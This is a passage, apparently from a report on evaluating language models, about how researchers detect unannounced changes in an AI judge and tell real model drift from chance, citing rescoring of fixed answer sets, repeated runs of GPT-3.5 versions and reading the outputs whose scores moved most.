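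Researchers can detect an unannounced change in a judge by having it rescore a fixed set of answers at regular intervals. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) does this by mixing a fixed set of human-labelled answers into the new material. If the scores on those answers move, the judge has changed. In simulated monitoring, this method caught a switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. Li uses a statistical test designed for continuous checking. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

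Re-scoring a fixed set of answers can't show that a judge misreads something new in the latest model version. Rodrigues's original judge never changed, so its scores on a fixed set would have stayed much the same even though the comparison was wrong.

Another control is to run one version of the tested model twice, which shows how much its answers change by chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, only 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains little of the difference.

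Finally, people can read the answers whose scores moved most to find what caused the change. Reading a few of GPT-4's programs was enough to reveal the quotation marks, and Rodrigues began to doubt the original result after reading 50 outputs. Developers can then remove the suspected cause and score the answers again, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did with the code. Reading is less useful when a small bias affects every answer, because no single answer will look wrongly scored.
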